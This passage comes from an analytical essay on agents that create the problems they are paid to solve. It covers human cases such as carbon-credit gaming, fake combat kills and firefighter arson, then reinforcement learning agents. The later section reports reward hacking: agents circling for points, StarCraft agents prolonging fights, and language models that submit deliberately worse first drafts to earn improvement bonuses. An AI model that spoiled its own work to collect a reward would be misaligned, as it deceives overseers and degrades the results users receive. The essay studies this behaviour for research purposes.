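Trial reports, sworn testimony and a confession make this the best documented of the older cases. Cox also published a long account of it, though he had an interest in presenting himself as the hero. The historian Ruth Paley argued in a 1989 essay on London thief-takers of the period that the case was not isolated. Parliament kept the rewards despite the case. In 1816 a court convicted George Vaughan, a member of the Bow Street patrol, of drawing men into burglary for the same kind of money, and Parliament abolished the fixed rewards two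 years later.

### Waste gas and carbon credits

Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, a gas that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories used to vent the HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by destroying it instead. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, kept out of the air. Buyers in rich countries used the credits to cover their own emissions.

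According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Under Kyoto accounting rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at the peak price, destroying a tonne of the gas brought in about €280,000 and cost less than €12,000. Nineteen projects earned over 540 million credits this way, around a third of the CDM's total supply.

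Michael Wara warned of the problem in a 2007 *Nature* article, *Is the global carbon market working?* He estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for reductions that would cost less than €100 million, and that the makers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. If 3% of a plant's output is HFC-23, each tonne of refrigerant comes with 30 kilograms of waste gas, which earns 351 credits when destroyed. At €10 a credit that is €3,510, so a plant could make money on refrigerant it could not sell.

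A factory could earn more credits by making more refrigerant or by turning a larger share of its output into HFC-23. The CDM's designers foresaw both, so they limited credits to plants that were already operating, capped the output that could earn credits at past levels, and allowed a waste share of at most 3%. Plants below those limits still had an incentive to increase both, and raising the waste share cost them very little.

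The limits also let Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, test whether plants produced extra waste gas to earn credits. When a plant reached its cap, further waste gas earned nothing until the next period, and the plants had to publish their monitoring data. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Schneider compared periods in which the plants could claim credits with periods in which they could not, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when no credits were available. The comparison is strong because it measures each plant against its own output at other times. If the extra gas had been an unavoidable result of making refrigerant, it would not have risen and fallen with the availability of credits.

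When a plant makes extra HFC-23 and then burns it, the gas does little direct harm to the climate, but the credits the plant earns lead to more emissions. Each credit lets a buyer in Europe emit a tonne of carbon dioxide that the rules would otherwise have forbidden, with no cut elsewhere to offset it. One needless tonne of HFC-23 could therefore allow 11,700 tonnes of extra carbon dioxide, even if the plant destroyed all of the gas.

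The effect on the total is less certain. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some plants received too many credits because they had increased their refrigerant output in 2001–2004, the years used to set their later allowance. Other plants received too few, and the study concluded that the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the scheme was less damaging overall, though some plants still responded to the reward by making more gas.

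The CDM's board reviewed several plants' requests for credits in 2010, and in 2011 it cut the waste share that could earn credits from 3% to 1%. The European Union went further and banned HFC-23 credits from its market starting in May 2013. In 2011, an official of China's CDM Fund responded with a threat that plants would stop burning the gas if nobody paid for it. In the model, an agent that can refuse to fix the machine has the same bargaining power.

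A second case comes from Russia, under a different Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation, which covered industrialized countries. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined the Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. All the projects raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region as one of the sites. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), output of the plants' main product did not increase to match, so a simple rise in demand for refrigerant cannot explain the extra gas.

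Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three large Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then increased production. The Russian state had to approve the projects, as was usual in this scheme. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that 97% of projects were under national regulation. Russia also held far more emission allowances than it needed, so it lost little by issuing too many credits, and its regulators had no strong reason to check the projects closely.

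The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* quotes Anja Kollmuss as saying that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings. Schneider sat on the CDM's executive board when the paper appeared, and declared this as a competing interest. A plant that makes more waste because waste earns money has created a problem whether or not anyone broke a rule. The Russian credits ended when Kyoto's first period finished in 2012 and Russia declined to take on targets for the second.

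### Civilians presented as guerrillas

In its war against the FARC guerrillas, the Colombian army measured success largely by how many guerrillas it killed. From 2002, under President Álvaro Uribe, the government strengthened the rewards for results, and soldiers could earn money, leave and promotion for a reported combat kill. Some units murdered civilians, put weapons beside the bodies and reported them as guerrillas. Colombians call these killings false positives. Many of the victims were poor young men whom recruiters had lured away from home by promising them work.

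The scandal broke in 2008, when the bodies of young men from Soacha, a poor town beside Bogotá, turned up hundreds of kilometres away, where the army had recorded them as killed in combat. The government dismissed 27 members of the army, including three generals. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal for crimes from the war, put the number of victims between 2002 and 2008 at 6,402.

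The murders may have risen simply because the war intensified. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, tested whether the rewards were responsible. They counted reported false positives in each municipality before and after the rewards became stronger, and compared places where colonels commanded the local brigades with places where generals did. The rewards should put more pressure on colonels, who need good results to become generals. They also compared places with weak and strong courts, because a soldier who expects no investigation risks less.

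False positives rose significantly more where more of the brigades had colonels in command, and where the courts were weaker. The researchers found no visible improvement in security in return, and the local courts deteriorated during the period. The army didn't assign colonels to brigades at random, so the places they commanded could have differed in some other way that mattered after 2002. But a general rise in fighting doesn't explain why the increase depended on the commander's rank. Errors in the counts probably make the link with weak courts look smaller than it is, because murders are less likely to come to light where courts are weak.

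This is faking in the terms used here, because the guerrillas the soldiers claimed to have killed did not exist. But unlike someone who logs a spill on a dry floor, the soldiers needed a dead body as evidence, and killing someone to produce it was far worse than breeding rats, as the farmers in Hanoi did. An inspector who checked only that each report came with a body and a rifle would have approved every report.

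### Which cases show creation

| Case | What people did | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobras in Delhi | Bred and released cobras | Legend | None from the time |
| Snakes elsewhere in British India | Bred snakes for the reward | Creation, if it happened | Rumour, and Curtis's unsourced claim |
| Rats in Hanoi | Farmed, smuggled and released rats | Creation and prolonging | Officials' reports, extent unknown |
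| Kelly and Ellis | Drew two men into a robbery | Creation | Confession and trials |
| Joshua Kidden | Accused a man of a robbery that never took place | Faking | Trial |
| HFC-23 under the CDM | Made extra waste gas | Creation | Plants' own data, total effect disputed |
| HFC-23 and SF6 in Russia | Made extra waste gas | Creation | Production data, intent unproven |
| False positives in Colombia | Murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas | Faking | Tribunal and statistical study |

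A problem can also grow under a bounty without anyone making it worse on purpose, so a rise in a pest's numbers doesn't prove that people are farming it. In 2007–08 the US Army post at Fort Benning in Georgia paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail, and the number of pigs rose. There were reports that some hunters faked kills by buying tails from meat processors, but wildlife researchers who studied the scheme attributed the rise mainly to the bait, which fed the pigs so well that they had more young and more of the young survived. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, whose loss hardly slows breeding.

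Each confirmed case was exposed by some piece of evidence, such as a rat without a tail, an accomplice who talked, or a jump in the monitoring data when credits became available. A rat catcher who bred a few rats in his cellar and killed them before handing in the tails would have left no such evidence. The confirmed cases therefore show that people sometimes create problems for a reward, but not how often, because they leave out anyone who wasn't caught.

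## Firefighters, guards and nurses who cause the emergencies they respond to

Most firefighters in the United States are volunteers, and many of them are not paid for putting out a fire. Fighting a fire still rewards them with excitement, a chance to use their training and the gratitude of their neighbours, and a small number of firefighters set fires to get these rewards.

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) describes dozens of cases. One firefighter in North Carolina set fire to an occupied house and then came back to rescue the family. A 19-year-old firefighter had called in every fire he was charged with setting, and said he just liked to put them out. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, a former volunteer wanted to rejoin his department, but the chief was reluctant. He and six others planned to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and regain the chief's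 confidence. The fire trapped him inside and killed him.

### How many firefighters set fires

As with bounties, the known cases involve only people who got caught, and no American agency counts even those. The three national systems that cover arson do not track fires that firefighters set, according to the U.S. Fire Administration. In 1994 the National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC) surveyed fire chiefs, firefighters and fire marshals in every state. It got 85% of its forms back, but most states had no accurate figures.

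NVFC's *Firefighter Arson* gives the usual estimate, which is that the number of media reports suggests police probably arrest over 100 firefighters a year for arson, out of more than a million. The web page for NVFC's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) states the same figure as fact and doesn't mention media reports. Some cases never reach the news. Frankel, in *Why Do Some Firefighters Start Fires?*, writes that some departments quietly push out members they suspect, and quotes a former federal agent who believes that most cases stay unknown. But some of the people arrested are presumably innocent.

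Even so, the estimate allows a rough comparison with men in general. FireRescue1, a trade site, puts the number of American firefighters at 1,115,000, so a hundred arrests a year is about 9 per 100,000. In *Arrests by Age, 2019*, an FBI table, police forces covering 229.7 million people report 5,442 arson arrests of people aged 16 or over. If four in five were men, about the usual share, the rate for men of that age was about 5 per 100,000. Firefighters, nearly all of them men, would then be arrested for arson at about twice the rate of men in general.

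The gap is probably wider among the young. By the same method, men aged 16 to 29 had an arson arrest rate of 7 to 8 per 100,000. At that rate, police would arrest about 20 of the roughly 268,000 firefighters in that age group each year. The actual number is probably above 50, because most known offenders are young. This suggests that young firefighters are at least two or three times as likely as other young men to be arrested for arson. However, the estimate relies on a count of news stories, and an error of a factor of two in that count would remove much of the difference.

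Between 2001 and 2004, a police task force in New South Wales, Australia, investigated about 1,500 suspicious fires and charged 50 people, 11 of them volunteer firefighters, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Firefighter arson* (2005). The state's Rural Fire Service had 69,000 members, about 1% of the population, yet its members made up 22% of the people charged.

Much of this apparently huge excess may come from where the members live and how detectives work. Rural volunteers live near the bush, where many of these fires start. A veteran investigator writes in Fire Engineering's *Tools To Help Prevent Firefighters from Becoming Arsonists* that detectives consider firefighters among the first suspects in a serial arson case, which makes those who set fires more likely to be caught than other arsonists. One person is charged for every 30 fires, so nobody knows who set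 most of the rest.

### Whether the job attracts fire-setters or makes them

If people who like setting fires tend to join fire departments, the higher arrest rate is a selection effect, and changing the job's rewards would do little to lower it. Selection was once the common explanation. Nolan Lewis and Helen Yarnell, who published the first large study of arsonists in 1951, thought firefighters who set fires were insignificant men with "grandiose social ambitions", according to FireRescue1's *Crossing the line from firefighter to arsonist*.

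Two 1990s profiles of firefighters who set fires, one by the FBI and one by the South Carolina Forestry Commission, seem to support the view that these men were inclined to arson before they joined. Both describe a white man between 17 and his mid-twenties, from an unstable home, with a bad relationship with his father, poor school results and a low-paid job. Most of these features go back to childhood, so the fire service can't have caused them. But neither profile has a comparison group, and a rural volunteer department may have many young men with low-paid jobs and difficult fathers who never set a fire.

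The samples were also small and included only people who had been caught. The FBI studied 25 cases, from seven states and one Canadian province, in which 75 firefighters had set 182 fires, according to the U.S. Fire Administration. Frankel instead describes interviews with 66 jailed firefighters, so it isn't clear which firefighters the FBI profile is based on. The South Carolina commission drew up its profile when arrests of volunteers in the state were unusually high. Officers in South Carolina and the FBI consider the profiles remarkably accurate, but the Australian Institute of Criminology knew of no formal evaluation of either.

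Some firefighters would be fire-setters even if the job did not especially attract such people. *Unraveling the Inferno*, a psychiatric paper on arson, cites a study that found firesetting in 1% of Americans, and estimates that 13.6% to 17% of teenagers do it. If firefighters were typical of the population, about 11,000 of them, or 1% of the American fire service, would be fire-setters. That group alone could account for a hundred arrests a year.

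There is some evidence that the job itself contributes to arson by firefighters. The International Association of Fire Chiefs advises its members that most firefighter arsonists began setting fires only after they joined. This seems to rest partly on offenders' own accounts, and a convicted firefighter has reason to blame the job for a habit he already had. The FBI also found that offenders typically had less than three years' service, but a recruit who joined because he loved fire would also start early.

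Group cases are harder to explain by selection alone. In most of the cases studied by Matthew Hinds-Aldrich, a fire-science professor whom Frankel interviewed, at least two firefighters from the same department had worked together. If one firefighter in a thousand independently had the urge to set fires, someone with the urge in a department of thirty would have a colleague who shared it only about 3% of the time. The FBI concluded that most offenders act alone, but its 25 cases involved 75 people, so some of the cases must have involved groups.

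Friends may set fires together, and a group is easier to catch because one member can confess. Accounts of these groups mostly describe boredom. Volunteers train for hundreds of hours and then wait in small towns where little burns. In St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, investigators said that firefighters burned eight abandoned homes out of boredom, then went back to their stations to wait for the call. Frankel, who may be writing about the same men, reports that firefighters from two rural districts in Louisiana set dozens of fires a year and called them "parties". In FireRescue1's *6 ways to reduce firefighter-set fires*, Hinds-Aldrich said that many offenders think they are doing good, and cited two Illinois firefighters who burned down known crack houses.

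The closest thing to an experiment comes from South Carolina, where arrests of firefighters fell from 47 in 1994 to 30 in 1995 and three in 1996, as the state began to warn departments that it would not tolerate arson. A training session might end a habit that friends treat as a game, but it would not usually end a lasting compulsion to set fires. However, arrests could also have fallen without any change in behaviour if the state first caught a backlog of arsonists. Officials also began the campaign when arrests were at their highest, so some decline was likely anyway.

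Being a firefighter probably leads some people to set fires who otherwise wouldn't, and selection alone doesn't explain the groups of firefighters who set them. But nobody has compared the same firefighters with and without the reward, as Schneider did with refrigerant plants.

Fires set by firefighters have led to deaths, even if, as Hinds-Aldrich told Frankel, the behaviour is "not really malicious". In 2009 Caleb Lacy, a volunteer on Long Island, was tired of emergency calls that weren't fires. He set a fire in the only stairwell of a neighbour's building, planning to be the first firefighter back at the scene, and killed a mother and three children. In Missouri in 2001, a volunteer died when his truck overturned on the way to a barn fire that another volunteer confessed to starting.

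### When pay depends on the call-out

For some firefighters the reward is also money. Leonard Gregg was a part-time firefighter for the Bureau of Indian Affairs on the Fort Apache reservation in Arizona, and he had no work for much of the year. In June 2002 he set fire to dry grass, and he was one of the first people called to fight the blaze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona Firefighter Held in Setting Blaze*. The work reportedly paid $8 an hour. His fire merged with one that a lost woman had lit to attract a helicopter, and together they burned about 469,000 acres and hundreds of homes. He told the authorities that he had been trying to make work for himself, according to Firehouse's *Ex-Firefighter Gets 10 Years in Arizona Blaze*. The judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to pay $27 million.

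Gregg stood to gain perhaps a few hundred dollars. As in the two-state model, the damage did not reduce his pay, and he earned almost nothing by waiting. He also had motives other than money. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A Hard Life but Good Job, Then Arrest*, summer fire work gave men like him respect as well as a half-decent wage.

Other American cases involve similarly mixed motives. James King, a seasonal firefighter in California, admitted setting one fire for "a little extra pay" and reportedly set another to see how fast it would spread. Benjamin Cunha, also in California, admitted setting at least 30 wildland fires in 2006 and 2007. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office that prosecuted him, he wanted to overcome boredom, earn overtime and impress his peers, so it is hard to say how many he would have set without overtime pay.

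The crew in Ragusa, Sicily, is a clearer example of pay as an incentive. Volunteers there earned about €10 an hour on emergency calls. In 2017 the Polizia di Stato, Italy's state police, accused all 15 members of a volunteer squad of defrauding the state, and some of them of arson. The police allege that between 2013 and 2015 the squad created emergencies by setting fires and faked others by phoning in false alarms. Nearly all the members admitted responsibility under questioning, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano.

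Emergency Live's *Handcuffs for the Chief of Volunteer Fire Fighters of Ragusa* reports that the inquiry began when other firefighters noticed how often volunteer crews were going out. In Adnkronos' *Incendi* (2017), the head of a firefighters' union, Antonio Brizzi, blamed the pay and said that real volunteers work for free. His union had an interest in saying so, because volunteers who earn the same hourly rate as its members compete with them for work. The rate can't be the whole explanation, because other volunteers in Italy earned it without, as far as anyone knows, lighting fires. But all 15 members of the squad are accused, and it seems unlikely that they all joined because they were drawn to fire.

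A firefighter's rewards can also lead someone else to set fires. In 1995 Charmian Glassman, a 60-year-old grandmother, set 11 fires near Mount Shasta in California so that her son, a forest firefighter, could prove himself a hero, according to the writer Sue Russell. Frankel describes what may be the same case, in which the son earned money only when he was called out. The reward went to the son, who did nothing wrong in either account.

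### Guards, a police officer and two nurses

Security guards can also cause the emergencies they are there to prevent, though their reasons are often less clear. In 1970 a British guard named Musgrove, on a night patrol for the firm Securicor, threw a match onto some cartons in the factory he was checking. The fire got out of control and did £615,000 of damage. The case reached the House of Lords in 1980 as a contract dispute, *Photo Production v Securicor*. The trial judge could not establish why Musgrove lit the fire or whether he meant it to be more than a small one. Michael Huston, a guard at Universal Studios in Los Angeles, went to prison for lighting the fire that burned part of its outdoor sets in 1990. A guard may stand to gain from handling an emergency well, but neither case shows that this was the motive, and boredom or anger could also explain the fires.

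The motive is better documented in the case of Jimmy Pearson, a Los Angeles police officer. As the Turkish team was leaving the 1984 Olympics, Pearson announced that he had found a bomb on a bus carrying its luggage, and pulled out the wires. People treated him as a hero until he confessed soon afterwards that he had planted it. He would have received the same praise whether the device was a real danger or a fake.

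Richard Angelo, a nurse on Long Island, injected hospital patients with drugs that stopped their breathing. In 1987 one of them managed to press the call button, and tests found one of the drugs in his body. Angelo, who was also a volunteer firefighter, said he had wanted to cause a crisis and then look competent by stepping in. A jury convicted him of killing four patients.

Niels Högel, an intensive-care nurse at hospitals in Oldenburg and then Delmenhorst in northern Germany, gave patients drugs that caused cardiac arrest so that he could try to resuscitate them. At a trial in 2014–15 he described feeling euphoric when he succeeded. In 2019 a court in Oldenburg convicted him of 85 murders and acquitted him on 15 other counts for lack of proof.

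Högel's killings went on for years, partly because cardiac arrests are common in intensive care. German media reported that deaths and resuscitations at the Oldenburg hospital had more than doubled when he was on duty. Colleagues there became suspicious, but the hospital let him leave with a good reference, and he went on killing in Delmenhorst until a colleague caught him in 2005. Police later exhumed more than 130 bodies, but families had cremated many others. The 85 convictions also leave out the patients he revived, who would have had no reason to suspect that he had caused their cardiac arrests.

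Journalists and investigators often call this behaviour "hero syndrome", but neither of the main psychiatric manuals lists it as a diagnosis. The label seems to explain what someone did but only describes it. Pyromania is a recognized diagnosis, but according to *Looking for pyromania*, a study of Finnish men who had repeatedly committed arson, it is rare and seldom explains repeated firesetting. An employer who looks for people with a syndrome may also overlook the rewards the job offers everyone.

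### Suspicion by profile: Richard Jewell

Early on 27 July 1996, Richard Jewell, a security guard at the Atlanta Olympics, noticed an abandoned backpack under a bench in a crowded park. He alerted the police and helped move people away. The bomb inside killed one woman and injured more than a hundred people, and without Jewell it would probably have killed many more.

Three days later an Atlanta newspaper reported that the FBI suspected Jewell of planting the bomb. The idea was not absurd, since Pearson had done something similar at an Olympics twelve years earlier. Jewell was a white man of 33 who lived with his mother, had worked in law enforcement and was keen to return to it. FBI agents questioned him on the pretext of making a training video, and searched his home in front of television cameras. But someone had phoned in a warning from a call box several blocks away while Jewell was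 in the park. Prosecutors cleared him after 88 days, and in 2005 Eric Rudolph pleaded guilty to the bombing.

Jewell's case shows how little investigators can learn from a profile about a rare crime. Suppose a profile fits 80 of the 100 firefighters whom police arrest in a year, but also fits one in ten of all firefighters. It would pick out about 111,500 people, of whom about one in 1,400 would be arrested that year. It would also miss the other 20, and a profile would have missed the grandmother at Mount Shasta. Hinds-Aldrich, in his talk to fire chiefs, called the FBI's effort largely unsuccessful for these reasons. In 1994, state fire officials in South Carolina asked every station to post such a profile, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

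Evidence about a particular fire is much more useful. King once asked a colleague what he should do if a fire started in front of the station, and nine days later one did. He had also alerted his crew to a fire that nobody else could see or smell. Investigators watched him for five weeks. They suspected him because of things that an innocent firefighter would be unlikely to say or know, whereas Jewell had done what guards are supposed to do. Almost every honest firefighter will sometimes be the first to arrive at a fire, just as guards will sometimes be the first to find a suspicious bag.

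### What does not depend on being human

Some features of these cases would matter for any agent. The work rewards repair more than prevention. A volunteer who persuades a farmer to clear dry grass gets neither the excitement of a callout nor thanks for preventing a fire. In the two-state model, an agent gains more from creating problems when problems are rarer. This matches the accounts of arson by firefighters in idle rural departments, although busier departments have had arsonists too.

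These agents also had easy access to the means. Gregg needed only a match, and Högel already had the drugs, the syringe and a patient who could not object, so creating a problem took almost no effort. It was also hard to establish who was responsible, because fires and cardiac arrests can happen without anyone causing them. John Orr had a particular advantage because he was the chief arson investigator in Glendale, California, while he was setting fires, one of which killed four people. Officials told the U.S. Fire Administration that they might never have caught him without a fingerprint on a partly burned device.

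Other features of these cases come from human psychology. Boredom makes waiting unpleasant for people, whereas the model's agent loses nothing by waiting. People also want to impress a father or a chief, enjoy the noise and danger of a fire, and tell themselves that burning an empty house hurt no one. A machine need not have these motives, so the cases give no reason to expect it to act on them.

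But human psychology also restrains people. Any firefighter could set a fire, and nearly all get some satisfaction from fighting one well, but police arrest only about one in 11,000 of them for arson in a given year. Even allowing for many undetected cases, something must hold back the great majority, such as fear of prison, loyalty to colleagues or concern for people who might be inside the building. The only restraint on the agent in the model is the fine. The low rate among firefighters is therefore a poor guide to how often another kind of agent would cause the emergencies it responds to.

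## Learning agents that recreate or prepare the problems they are paid to remove

A program trained by reinforcement learning starts out without whatever keeps nearly all firefighters from lighting fires. Researchers can train the same program with and without a given reward and compare the results. The older cases come from games and simulations, where an agent repeatedly earns points for what should have been one piece of work. The newer ones come from attempts to train language models, which are programs that produce text, to correct their own mistakes. In some of those training runs, the models began to make more mistakes.

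### Bicycles, boats and shields

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added an intermediate reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. If we treat distance from the goal as the problem, the program recreated the problem on every lap, much as the vacuum cleaner does when it empties its bag. A matching penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward from each lap, which is the idea behind the shaping theorem.

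Ng, Harada and Russell mention the bicycle alongside a football-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in football. The agent stayed beside the ball and touched it as often as it could. This is a weaker example than the bicycle, because nothing got worse between touches and no touch fixed anything.

The best-known case of this kind is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used its score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. According to their account, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored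 on average 20% more than human players.

The boat comes close to being an agent that creates its own work, but it isn't quite one, though people sometimes cite it that way. Nobody wanted the targets gone, so knocking one over solves no problem, and they come back by themselves whatever the boat does. If the targets were patches of oil leaking from a broken pipe, the same circling would be cleanup work, and we could ask why the boat never closed the pipe. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been placed slightly differently. The scoring rule alone therefore didn't determine what the agent would do.

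Mikayel Samvelyan and others built a set of small battles in the combat game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and the units have to coordinate. The designers rewarded damage, measured as the hit points or shield points that an enemy lost. Protoss enemies regain their shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had chances to destroy Protoss units, they repeatedly let them recover and then damaged them again.

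Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and agents earn one point of reward for each point of damage. Killing the enemy straight away earns 150. If the agents instead wear down the shield and back off until it recovers, they earn another 50 each time they repeat this, and they can still kill the enemy at the end. The game's rules restored the shields, so the agents were prolonging a problem, like the mechanic who never mentions the leaking hose. After the designers removed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

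A reward based on the difference between two scores grows when the lower score falls as well as when the higher one rises. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Dennis and others in which one program, the adversary, set the difficulty of a robot-control task for two learners. The adversary was rewarded for the gap between their scores, because a large gap should mean that the task is hard but possible. It apparently learned to tell the learners apart, and made the task harder for the weaker-scoring one and easier for the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it recognised them. No program in this experiment repaired anything, so it isn't a case of creating a problem to solve it. But a reward for improvement between a first attempt and a second also grows when the first score falls.

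### Why developers pay for corrections

Language models are poor at checking their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 500 mathematics problems, then told it that each solution might contain an error and asked it to try again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

When the researchers tried the obvious remedy of rewarding the model for a correct second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. This policy is as good as any on the training problems, but it helps less with new ones, since even the trained models got about 40% of those wrong the first time. A model that could find its own errors would correct some of those answers.

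Two other groups had the same difficulty with different tasks. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that redraws a chart from a picture. They ran the code, showed the model the result or the error message, and asked for a second draft. When they rewarded only the second draft, the model resubmitted its first draft unchanged in 46.9% of cases. They attribute this to the model being poor at revising. When the first draft ran, a changed second draft was slightly worse on average, so copying was safer.

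*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds parts of objects in photographs, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box, criticises it and then draws a final box. Early in training it often tightened a loose box, in one case cutting a cat's head and paws out of a box that should have held only the torso. As its first boxes got better, it made fewer changes.

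So each group added a reward for improving on the first answer. This rewards the agent for solving a problem that it also supplies, like the programmer with a bonus for fixing bugs in her own code. If the agent gave a wrong first answer in order to earn the reward for correcting it, that would count as creating a problem.

### A bonus that left first answers alone

In SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues, a model answers each problem twice. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α was 10 in the main experiments. The total is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), so a model that is wrong and then right earns 1 + α, and a model that is right twice earns 2. Any α above 1 therefore favours a wrong first answer, provided that this answer gets credit for the whole sum.

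| First answer, second answer | Whole sum, with α = 10 | What SCoRe credited to the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 |

The bonus did not lead the model to give worse first answers. They were right 60.0% of the time with or without it, while the bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%. On a set of 164 programming problems, first attempts scored 53.7% before training and 52.4% after, which is two fewer correct. The researchers do not report a run without the bonus on that set.

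One possible reason is that SCoRe penalizes the model when its answers drift from those of a fixed reference model, but the penalty was small. SCoRe measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each model is to produce a given answer. If the reference model gets a problem wrong half the time, getting it wrong every time requires a divergence of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers multiplied the divergence by 0.01 in the stage of training that used the bonus, so the minimum penalty is about 0.007. If the reference model gets the problem wrong only once in a hundred tries, the minimum is still below 0.05, while the gain from a planted error in the table is 9.

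An earlier stage of training penalized changes to first answers ten times as heavily. That stage offered no bonus, so its penalty cannot have been what later stopped the model from exploiting one.

The last column of the table explains the result much better. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues say that they credited each answer only with the reward it earned immediately. The first answer therefore gained 1 for being right and nothing for what followed. The bonus went to the second answer, after the first was already fixed. In effect, the training split one program into two workers, one rewarded for getting the problem right and the other for improving on whatever it received. The second worker would have benefited from a bad first answer but had no direct way to cause one. Training the second answer could still have changed the first, because the same network produces both, but the identical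 60.0% suggests that this effect was small.

The researchers also tried passing part of the later reward back to the first answer, discounted by a factor γ of 0.8, with α lowered to 1. The first answer then earns r₁ + 0.8(r₂ + r₂ − r₁), which simplifies to 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂. A correct first answer still adds a little to the reward, so this version gives no reason to spoil it, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. In general the weight on r₁ is 1 − γα, which turns negative once γα exceeds 1. With α kept at 10 and the same discount, the weight would be −7, but the paper gives no result for that combination. SCoRe is thus good evidence that a bonus for correction is safe when the first answer gets no credit for it, but it doesn't show what happens when the first answer gets credit and the weight on r₁ is negative.

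Even with full credit, ordinary mistakes would not increase the model's reward. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers and changed about 2.3% of its right ones to wrong. At those rates, the reward would average 0.145 × 11, or about 1.6, after a wrong first answer and 0.977 × 2 − 0.023 × 9, or about 1.7, after a right one. The model would gain only from errors it can reliably correct. A learner has to happen on the convenient mistake and the sure correction together before training can reinforce the combination.

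### Two bonuses that spoiled them

In the chart experiment the learner did find the trick. Tang and colleagues scored each draft from 0 to 1 for how well its chart type, layout, text and colours matched the original. In the basic setting, the reward for a pair of drafts was the second draft's score. In a second run they added 0.1 whenever the second draft scored higher than the first, and in a third they also added half of the first draft's score. The table shows the trained models' scores, out of 100, on a separate benchmark.

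| Reward on top of the second score | First drafts that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 for improving | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 for improving, plus half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the small bonus, more than a third of the first drafts failed to run, and those that ran were much worse than before. Unlike SCoRe, this training credited the reward for the whole pair to both drafts. A bad first draft did not lower that reward, which counted only the second draft's score and the bonus, and it made the bonus nearly certain.

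A bonus of a tenth of a point can have a large effect because the training method rescales rewards. It samples eight pairs of drafts for each chart, subtracts the group's average reward from each pair's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven pairs receive 0.84 and one, with a bungled first draft, receives 0.94. That pair is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. With a bonus of 0.01, it would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above. Tang and colleagues noticed something similar elsewhere in their work, where the exact weight of each part of the reward made little difference.

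The exploit also makes the gain from first draft to second a misleading measure of how well the agent corrects itself. Among charts that ran both times, the average gain was 0.21 points without the bonus and 10.11 with it. Second drafts were 0.4 points better with the bonus, and the rest of the increase came from worse first drafts.

Adding half of the first score to the reward stopped the collapse, but by the arithmetic the model should still have had an incentive to plant flaws. If it makes its first draft worse by ε, it loses ε/2 and still collects 0.1, so it gains from any flaw smaller than 0.2. A flaw of 0.05 would add 0.075 to the reward. The trained model did not exploit this. It submitted the same code twice in 55.6% of cases and improved hardly any charts. Perhaps models first discover the exploit in training by writing code that crashes, which would lose about 0.4 under this reward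 and so is no longer worthwhile.

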